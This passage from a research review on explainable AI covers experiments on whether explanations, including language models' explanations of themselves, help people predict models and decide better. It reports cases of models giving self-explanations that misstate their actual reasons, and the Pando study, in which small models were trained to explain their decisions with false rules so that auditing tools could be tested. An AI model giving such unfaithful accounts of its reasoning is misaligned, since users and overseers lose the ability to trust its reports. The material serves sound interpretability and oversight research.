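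The best black box and the best interpretable model were within one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy on both tasks. But tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they care about the quarter that the model ranks highest. In that quarter, 85 per cent of the best black box's picks were correct, compared with 78 per cent for the best interpretable model.

Bell and colleagues say that black boxes may often be both the most accurate and the most explainable models, but their experiment is too weak to support that. Each person predicted one output per model, and the cases came from only four profiles, so the results depend heavily on which profiles were used. Everyone also saw a list of the features that mattered most to the model overall, including the people with the supposedly unexplained random forest. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of explanation,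 and the shorter one did at least as well. A short list of features may be easier to use than a tree diagram or a formula.

People do not reliably find "interpretable" models easier. They predicted a formula better than a black box when the formula had two features, but worse when it had eight. Participants in one study liked decision trees, while those in another misread them. The type of model seems to matter less than how much a person has to take in at once.

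### Experiments since 2025

Few studies so far ask people to predict a model's output. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 7 per cent of papers proposing a counterfactual explanation method tested it on users in any way. Studies that do recruit people often ask only for their opinions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, 167 participants rated explanations for qualities such as accuracy and satisfaction but made no predictions.

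Röber and colleagues included a prediction test. They divided 236 people into four groups and asked them to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group saw no explanations, one saw feature importance scores, one saw counterfactuals that named a single changed house, and one saw counterfactuals that gave a range for each feature. Participants then saw new houses without any help and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction.

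No type of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the model. In the earlier round, when participants could see the model's prediction and the explanation together, those given ranges estimated the true price more accurately than the group without explanations. Röber and colleagues count this as better understanding of the model, but participants could have improved just by moving their estimates towards the model's, which were generally better than their own. The benefit disappeared in the round without help, which is a fairer test of understanding.

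Much recent work on simulation concerns language models that explain themselves, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses Hase and Bansal's procedure to study them. Researchers have also begun to replace the human participants with models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of running human studies at scale, but warns that a language model standing in for a person can bypass the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a copy of the original network to predict its outputs with the help of explanations, and treats the copy's score as an approximation of how useful the explanations are to people. Arora and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that approximation, because their linear copy could use information that people couldn't.

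### Whether predicting a model helps anyone decide

Some researchers think all these experiments measure the wrong thing. An officer's job is to make good loans, and predicting the model is at most a step towards that. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) call prediction a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the decision that matters. They argue that it forces people to study the explanation. In real work people avoid mental effort where they can, even in medical diagnosis, so an explanation that helps an attentive participant may not help a busy officer.

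In one experiment, people saw photographs of 24 meals and an AI's explanation of how it judged their fat content. Some explanations showed four similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the proxy version, 183 participants predicted whether the AI would say that fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In the real version, other participants saw the AI's recommendation and made their own decision about the meal.

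People who were predicting the AI preferred and trusted the explanations with similar meals, while people who were making decisions preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients. Yet the decision-makers noticed the AI's mistakes more often when they saw similar meals, so a company that chose explanations by asking its staff which they preferred would have picked the ones that made errors harder to catch.

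This is good evidence against relying on people's preferences, whichever task they express them in. It is weaker evidence against prediction tests like Hase and Bansal's, because the proxy task lacked two of their safeguards. Participants saw the explanation of the case they had to predict. They also saw the true fat content, and because the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, they could have scored 75 per cent by ignoring the explanations and always giving the true answer.

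Other experiments support the objection better, because they show that success at predicting a model doesn't guarantee success at estimating prices, or vice versa. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study, people who could see the two-feature formula predicted the model best but estimated prices no more accurately. People given ranges in Röber and colleagues' study were no better at predicting the model, although they estimated prices more accurately.

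But the first claim of the accepted view is about prediction, so a prediction test tests it directly. Buçinca and colleagues themselves accept that such tests measure a person's mental model of the system while she is paying attention to it. Colin and colleagues go further and treat prediction as the standard for understanding, because people who have grasped the rules a model uses should be able to apply them to new cases. If an explanation fails with paid participants who have no other task, it is unlikely to work better at a busy bank.

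Predicting a model's output is also useful in itself for some people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give the example of field workers who apply a decision rule themselves. The loan officer is in a similar position when a refused applicant asks whether paying off his credit card would have changed the decision, and she can't resubmit the file while he waits.

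## Language models that explain themselves

If the bank's model were a chat model, the loan officer could ask it why it recommended a refusal. A self-explanation is a language model's account, in words, of why it gave an answer.

Like LIME and SHAP, self-explanation doesn't affect the model's performance or require access to its weights, but the user doesn't have to choose a reference distribution. A sentence can also describe how features interact, as in "the late payments counted against him only because his debts are already high", which a single number per feature can't. The officer can also ask follow-up questions. The main restriction is that the model has to be able to write, which rules out boosted trees and the tabular foundation models that now predict best on data like the bank's.

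LIME and SHAP calculate their numbers from the model's outputs on altered inputs, so those outputs constrain even a crude summary. When a language model explains itself, it generates the explanation the way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the reasons it gives match the computation behind its answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that developers train language models to imitate people explaining human decisions, which differs from training them to explain the models' own decisions.

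A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought, or it can answer first and justify the answer afterwards.

### Would the model stick to its reasons?

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork. The explanation was sensible, and anyone who read it would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

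They turned this kind of check into a test with four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Other language models write up to ten related questions that the explanation should help to settle.
3. A person infers from the explanation how the model will answer each one, or marks it as impossible to infer.
4. The model answers the questions, and the researchers compare.

The main score is precision:

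precision = (inferred answers that match the model's) / (questions for which the person could infer an answer)

A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between those questions. The explanation "humans do not consume meat" is more general than one about Muslims and pork because it implies answers to a wider range of questions.

The third step is difficult because people disagree about what an explanation implies. Given a model's explanation that a monkey won't outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, some participants thought they could infer the model's answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, since the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans. Others thought they couldn't. Chen and colleagues therefore told participants to infer an answer only if the explanation, together with common knowledge, logically implied one.

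On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. Reasons given before the answer were no more precise overall than reasons given after it. The test can detect bad explanations, because precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent when the researchers made the models justify the answer they had rejected. But precision barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01, compared with 0.39 between different people's plausibility ratings). Training models to give explanations people like may therefore not improve precision.

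The study didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without explanations. The models got about 76 per cent of the original questions right, so someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the model would be right might have come close to the same precision.

### What the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without the explanation. The normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

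gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors get 70 per cent of a chat model's loan decisions right without explanations and 78 per cent with them. The normalized gain is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible, which here is 0.08/0.30, or about 27 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean perfect prediction, zero would mean no benefit, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations misled the predictors. If accuracy had started at 90 per cent, the same eight-point improvement would be a gain of 80 per cent, so the normalized gain should be reported with the raw one.

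Mayne and colleagues turned seven tables into short written cases. Six cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income and responses to bank marketing. The seventh contains dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. From each table, they drew 1,000 pairs of similar cases. Most pairs were real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the impossible cases that LIME and SHAP can create. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all from 2025. Five language models, several of them also among the 18, were given the tested model's answer to one case in each pair and predicted its answer to the other.

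Explanations from all 18 models made predictions of their behaviour more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11 to 37 per cent. This gain averaged 43 per cent on the diabetes data but only 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas, and some models' explanations did not help on some datasets. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

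Some of the shortfall is due to chance, since a model whose answers to the same question vary is impossible to predict perfectly. For two of the models, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 78 per cent for one and 91 per cent for the other. The gain from the explanations was about 35 per cent for each, so most of the missing information was available in principle.

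Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations did so. The rate was about 7 per cent for the leading models and highest for the smallest one. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. Both choices killed the men, which is consistent with an unstated preference for sparing women, but two answers aren't enough to establish one. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same dilemma.

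Mayne and colleagues think these failures occur mainly because models have trouble putting into words how they use the features that matter to the task. Hidden social preferences don't seem to account for most of them. When predicting income, models were more likely to give a highly misleading explanation if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age.

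### Whether the model knows itself best

An explanation might help simply by reminding the predictor why anyone would give that answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used only the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Gain from self-explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
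| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Self-explanations were better than an outside model's explanations for every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an observer lacks. Part of the advantage could come from hidden reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but the Gemma models don't do this and still had an advantage.

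The advantage is small, though, because the outside explanations delivered about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore available to any capable model that saw the question and the answer. An outside model needs only an input and an output, so it could also write an explanation for boosted trees. But these outside models were explaining other language models, which probably represent heart disease much as the outside models do. A credit model may have learned a pattern that no language model would infer.

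### Odd behaviour in real conversations

A diagnosis based on about eight listed features is easy to explain, because the explanation can simply name the features. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour whose causes are less obvious. Their system searches a model's responses to real users' prompts for anything unexpected. It then edits the prompt in several ways and runs each version 30 times to see which edits change the behaviour.

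In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the system replaced these misleading names with a and b, the model made the mistake only once.

Karvonen and colleagues had predictors read a conversation and judge whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour, first without the model's own explanation and then with it. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and one about fifty times larger, using five predictors of varying strength, up to Claude Opus 4.8. Neither model's explanations improved any predictor's judgements.

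A model's explanation can miss the cause of its choice. In one example, the smaller Qwen model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who believed the stated reason would have expected the order not to matter.

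Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. They also chose behaviour that was unexpected, so their test gives little evidence about how well models explain ordinary answers. Still, users are most likely to ask for an explanation when a model has done something strange.

Training may improve models' explanations of themselves. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanation during training by how well an outside simulator can use it to predict the model. If accurate, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" would be a good explanation of a bad policy by this standard. Karvonen and colleagues trained their Qwen models on tens of thousands of investigated cases. Training them to write explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the models made confident, specific claims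 that were often wrong. Training them to answer yes or no to "would this edit change your behaviour?" worked better, making them about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same cases did just as well, so this experiment found no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported.

Qwen's larger model is from 2026, but it is not among the strongest models available in December 2026. There seem to be no published results of this kind for the strongest models, and the existing results are a poor basis for guessing how they would perform, since size made no clear difference among the commercial models of 2025.

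### People gain less than model judges

All the predictors in those two studies were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth also tested 28 people. The participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An officer in their position would become much more confident in her predictions with little improvement in accuracy.

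Model judges gained far more from the same kind of explanation. Averaged over explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict more without help. Part of this gain may have come from the judges being more willing to answer, rather than from better understanding. Hong and Roth recorded how often the judges guessed at all, which suggests that they could decline, and on one type of question the weaker judge was right only 40.5 per cent of the time without an explanation, which is worse than tossing a coin.

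The size of the gain also depended on how the researchers changed the question:

| Change to the question | People, without explanation | People, with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replace a key word ("car" becomes "sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Reverse an assumption ("if France had a president instead of a king") | 36% | 40% |
| Change a quantity ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
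| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each row covers only 100 predictions, so the order could change in a larger study. The participants' comments suggest why the rows might differ. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. They didn't help when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess.

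Without explanations, judges tended to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. The one clear benefit of explanations was to reduce this tendency when that answer was wrong. GPT-4's explanations reduced it by 20 to 30 points on the questions written by language models.

The gap between people and judges matters because nearly all the favourable evidence comes from judges. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But in Hong and Roth's study, judges and people made the same prediction only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

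*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* shows how a judge can do well for the wrong reason. Its tests used models that sort texts into categories, and half of the test cases were the models' mistakes, so a judge that always gave the correct category would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, judges that knew only the category names scored above 70 per cent. They evidently made many of the same mistakes as the models, and explanations changed few of their answers. Replacing the names with labels such as "Class 1" was meant to force the judges to use the explanations, but the highest score came from a dummy explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for. Mayne and colleagues' formula deals with the first problem by subtracting what a predictor can guess unaided, but it can't show whether a person would gain as much as the predictor did.

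### Models trained to explain themselves falsely

In all these studies, the researchers had to infer from a model's behaviour whether its explanation was true. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) instead built models whose rules they already knew. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each case had ten features, and each copy learned a random decision tree that used one to four of them.

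A third of the copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to explain them with a false rule based on entirely different features, and the rest learned no explanations. An auditor then received ten of a copy's decisions, along with either the copy's explanations or the output of one tool that inspects its internal workings. The auditor consisted of two language models. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the other 90 cases.

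The table gives the percentage of decisions that the auditor predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Information beyond the ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No explanation training | False explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
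| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked as well as or better than every internal tool when its explanations were truthful. When they were false or absent, gradients and relevance patching helped most, adding about three to five points. Both are attribution methods that use the weights to estimate how much each feature affects the output. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can label, gave no reliable gain, and neither did circuit tracing, which follows the paths that lead to an output.

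Zhong and colleagues prove a limit that explains part of this pattern. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the information the tool adds about the decision for someone who already has everything else. If the explanation gives the whole rule, I is zero for every tool.

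The tools that failed responded to the input, but mostly to the wrong aspect of it. Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to five of the features in the car-buying copies. Whether a feature was in the copy's rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the relevance patching scores, but only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores from the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate states into words. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which feature was being scored, regardless of the rule. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar result with three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of them helped their predictors, and one tool's descriptions almost never linked a cause to the behaviour it produced.

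The auditor scored only about two points lower with false explanations than with none, probably because it could check them against ten real decisions. A loan officer with a single applicant has less to check against. She also couldn't tell from the wording whether a model's explanations were true, since the false ones were just as confident.

The experiment is artificial in important ways, since the models are tiny, the rules are short, and the falsehoods were part of the training. A model trained in the ordinary way is unlikely to be wholly truthful or wholly false about itself. Even so, when the rule used four features and the copies had no explanation training, every method was right only about 57 to 61 per cent of the time.

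Another auditor used no language model and never looked inside the copies. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and combined their votes to predict the rest. It scored between 76 and 79 per cent, about as well as the gradients. Its one advantage was the information that the rule was a tree. This illustrates in practice what Günther and colleagues proved about SHAP and anchors, that what a user can learn depends on what she already knows about the form of the model.

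### Asking as the one general method

A bank that wanted a single explanation method for its chat models would have to choose between asking the models to explain themselves and using an attribution method such as SHAP. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also by Hong and Roth, compared the two. Three language models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about short passages, and a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The researchers computed the attributions with a version of SHAP adapted to written answers and put the results into template sentences.

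| What the predictor received | Rise in exactly correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| The sentence with the highest attribution | 10 to 17 points |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| The word with the highest attribution | −1 to 1 point |

The ranking depends on the form of the explanation as much as on the method. SHAP did better than asking for a justification afterwards, but only when it highlighted whole sentences. Reasoning written beforehand did best, partly because it contained information about the passage. For example, one question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the predictor correctly inferred from this that the model would give no answer. Such a note would help to predict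 any competent model, and reasoning from one model did help to predict the others, though less. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth's earlier study found an advantage for reasoning beforehand on yes-or-no questions.

Self-explanation therefore can't be the one method for every case, even among models that can write. It works best when the model describes itself truthfully, and the user usually can't tell whether it does. The tools that helped when explanations were false need access to the weights, so they are not model-agnostic, and a bank that buys only a vendor's answers can't use them. Such a bank can ask the model to explain some of its decisions, then have its own officers predict the model's decisions on slightly changed files. It can compare their accuracy with that of officers who saw no explanations. It would need to repeat the test for each kind of decision, because a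 model that explains its diabetes predictions well may explain its moral choices badly.

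## Experiments on trust and reliance

In Hong and Roth's experiment, people who read GPT-4's explanations predicted its answers hardly any better than before, but became much more confident in their predictions. According to the first claim of the accepted view, explanations earn trust because they let users predict the model. But if an explanation can raise confidence without improving prediction, it may raise trust in the same way. A loan officer could then trust a model more because of its explanations, yet be no better at telling when to follow it.

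### Trust, reliance and the reasons for them

Reported trust is what people say about a model in a questionnaire, while reliance is what they do with its recommendations. An officer might rely on a model she distrusts because her manager questions every override. She might also rate the model highly and still overrule it whenever she has met the applicant. Neither measure shows whether she follows the right recommendations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) call accepting a wrong recommendation overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. Reliance is appropriate to the extent that a person avoids both.

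Trust can also have good or bad causes. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as believing that a model will keep to some agreement, called a contract, and accepting the risk that it won't. For the officer, the contract might be that the model estimates defaults accurately, and the risk is a loan that goes bad. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

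This definition suggests an experiment in which someone secretly makes the model worse. Warranted trust would fall, but an officer who trusts the model because its screens look expensive would go on trusting it. Distrust can also be warranted or unwarranted, so *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) concludes that designers should try to prevent unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust, rather than simply raise trust.

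Jacovi and colleagues accept the standard view that people trust a model in order to anticipate what it will do, but they point out that someone can trust a model without being able to anticipate it. They describe how an explanation could produce warranted trust. For example, a credit model might be right only half the time overall but much more often for one group of applicants. If an explanation reveals this, a loan officer can trust the model for that group, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

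A model's reasoning can warrant a user's trust only if she understands the model's actual reasoning and has her own idea of what good reasoning would look like. A layperson can follow a small decision tree for diagnosing a disease and still have no basis for judging it. Warranted trust can also come from a good record on representative cases, which requires no explanation.

### Finding the model's mistakes

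Suppose the credit model's recommendation is right for 80 of every 100 applicants. The decision is yes or no, so the officer decides correctly whenever she follows a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one. The table shows some ways she might use the recommendations, with made-up figures.

| What the officer does | Right recommendations followed (of 80) | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 20) | Correct decisions |
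| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows all of them | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrides 20 at random | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Uses her own judgement | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Sees explanations and follows more of everything | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| Sees explanations and spots more mistakes | 76 | 14 | 90 |

An officer who follows every recommendation scores 80 per cent without reading any explanations. Explanations can improve her score only by helping her identify the 20 applicants for whom the recommendation is wrong. In the fourth row, explanations have made her more trusting and more reliant, but her total number of correct decisions is unchanged because she gains four and loses four others.

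Let w be the share of right recommendations she overrides and c the share of wrong ones. Then

accuracy = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.2 × c

This is above 0.8 only if c is more than four times w, meaning she must be over four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, she would have to be over 19 times as likely. So as models improve, it gets harder for an officer to increase accuracy by overriding them, and an explanation has to be much more informative to help her.

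### Explanations and reported trust

People generally say they trust explained models more. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants made decisions about 15 loan applications with each of several AI systems and then filled in questionnaires. Average trust was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones, 3.87 with ones that took account of the context, and 4.22 with ones participants could explore. The difference between the lowest and highest figures is about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. But the trust questionnaire included a question about whether the system was predictable, and people can feel able to predict a model without being able to do so.

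The average effect across the literature is much smaller. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. By the usual convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, though they call their result moderate in the abstract. Explainability accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in trust. If half the people in an experiment saw explanations, a correlation of this size would mean their average trust was roughly 0.4 standard deviations higher than the other half's.

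A correlation with trust can't show whether the trust is warranted. To test that, researchers have to vary the quality of the model as well as the explanation. The loan study included a good AI system and a worse one. Explorable explanations increased people's confidence in the good system the most, which suggests that some of the added trust was warranted. Experts' trust matched the quality of the two systems, while novices responded most to whether there was an explanation. *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) sets out a cleaner test, in which a fraud-detection AI is either accurate or inaccurate and comes with or without explanations. The results are still to come.

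Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked people to rate six styles of explanation in scenarios that included a refused loan. Some explanations compared the applicant with someone who got the loan, some described what he would have had to change, and some listed every cause. No style was the favourite everywhere, because ratings depended on who the people were and what the decision was about. People did not generally prefer comparisons or find them easier to understand, although researchers often recommend them as the most natural form. Choosing the most popular style may not matter much, since ratings in Hase and Bansal's study were a poor guide to how well explanations helped people predict the model.

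### Whether people decide better

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people working with AI to people working alone, and to whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. It uses 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measures the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

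When the person was better at the task than the AI, the pair outperformed both of them (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate at each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. They identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, the officer will find it hardest to spot the model's errors when its predictions about borrowers are generally better than hers.

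Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By late October 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. The analysis was exploratory, and people can make a larger gain without relying on the AI appropriately. If the AI is better than they are, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will improve their scores.

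To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare people who see a recommendation and an explanation with people who see only the recommendation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined such experiments with 7,706 participants. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If officers' scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that would be about one more correct decision in every hundred.

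Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for risk of bias from sources such as unclear methods for assigning people to groups.

| Risk of bias | Gain from explanations (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The type of explanation didn't matter much either. Feature attributions such as LIME and SHAP improved accuracy by 0.11 standard deviations and similar examples improved it by 0.07, while counterfactuals reduced it by 0.02. The differences between the three were not significant.

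Atf and Lewis's correlation corresponds to a rise in trust of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times the improvement in accuracy. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But if explanations raised trust mainly by helping people tell good recommendations from bad ones, accuracy would probably have improved more.

### Following good and bad advice alike

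Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, explain why earlier studies had seemed more encouraging. In each study they reviewed, explanations helped people do better, but the AI alone would have outperformed them. In one, people alone identified deceptive reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and people with the AI 75 per cent. An explanation could improve the result there simply by persuading people to accept the AI's answer.

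To rule this out, they recruited 1,626 people for tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. In the review tasks, they earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90 per cent, which they couldn't do by copying an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME usually generated the explanation by highlighting a set of words.

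On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent. With the AI's recommendation and confidence they scored 89 per cent, better than people or the AI scored alone. When LIME's highlights were added, they scored 88 per cent. The other tasks gave the same result, and explanations written by a person were no better than LIME's.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the fourth row of the officer's table. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on the books obvious and learned to ignore the AI.

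The researchers also tried to make people more sceptical by highlighting evidence for the opposite answer as well when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but they didn't score significantly higher. Disagreeing with the AI helps only if people can work out the right answer themselves.

The loan officer already has a rough indication of the AI's confidence, because she can see that its estimate of 31 per cent is not far above the limit of 25. On this evidence, a LIME chart beside the estimate would probably make her more willing to accept it without improving her decisions. Other kinds of explanation can also make people less critical. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its obvious mistake about an unusual apartment.

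### Making mistakes easy to see

Explanations sometimes reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, the explanation gives them no reason to check. They tested this on 731 people in five studies, in which an AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people had managed alone in a pilot. It explained its answer by highlighting a path from the start to the exit, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong.

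In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the path as without it. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, the path reduced overreliance, and people's decisions also became more accurate. Solving such a maze takes a long time, but anyone can follow a coloured line and see whether it crosses a wall.

In the other studies, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, for example when the researchers drew the path instead of describing it in words ("left, up, right"). It also fell when people earned more money for correct answers. So overreliance is at least partly a choice, and a bank could reduce it by giving officers more time or better reasons to check.

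However, a path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because it proves the answer right or wrong. A SHAP chart entry such as "+12 points for debt ratio" describes how the model reached its estimate, but an officer can't tell from it whether the applicant will repay. The chart could still help her find some mistakes. If it showed that late payments added six points, and she knew the bank had recorded them in error, she would have good reason to override the model. The maze studies suggest that explanations are most useful when they direct people to something they can verify quickly.

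### Learning from outcomes

People might also learn when to trust a model by finding out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. People who saw explanations but no correct answers did worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone (g = −0.31). Human–AI pairs tended to beat that baseline when people saw both (g = 0.3), but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

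No study in the set varied this feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies might explain the result. Bansal and colleagues' experiment only partly supports attributing the result to feedback. Their participants learned the correct answer each time, and people with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

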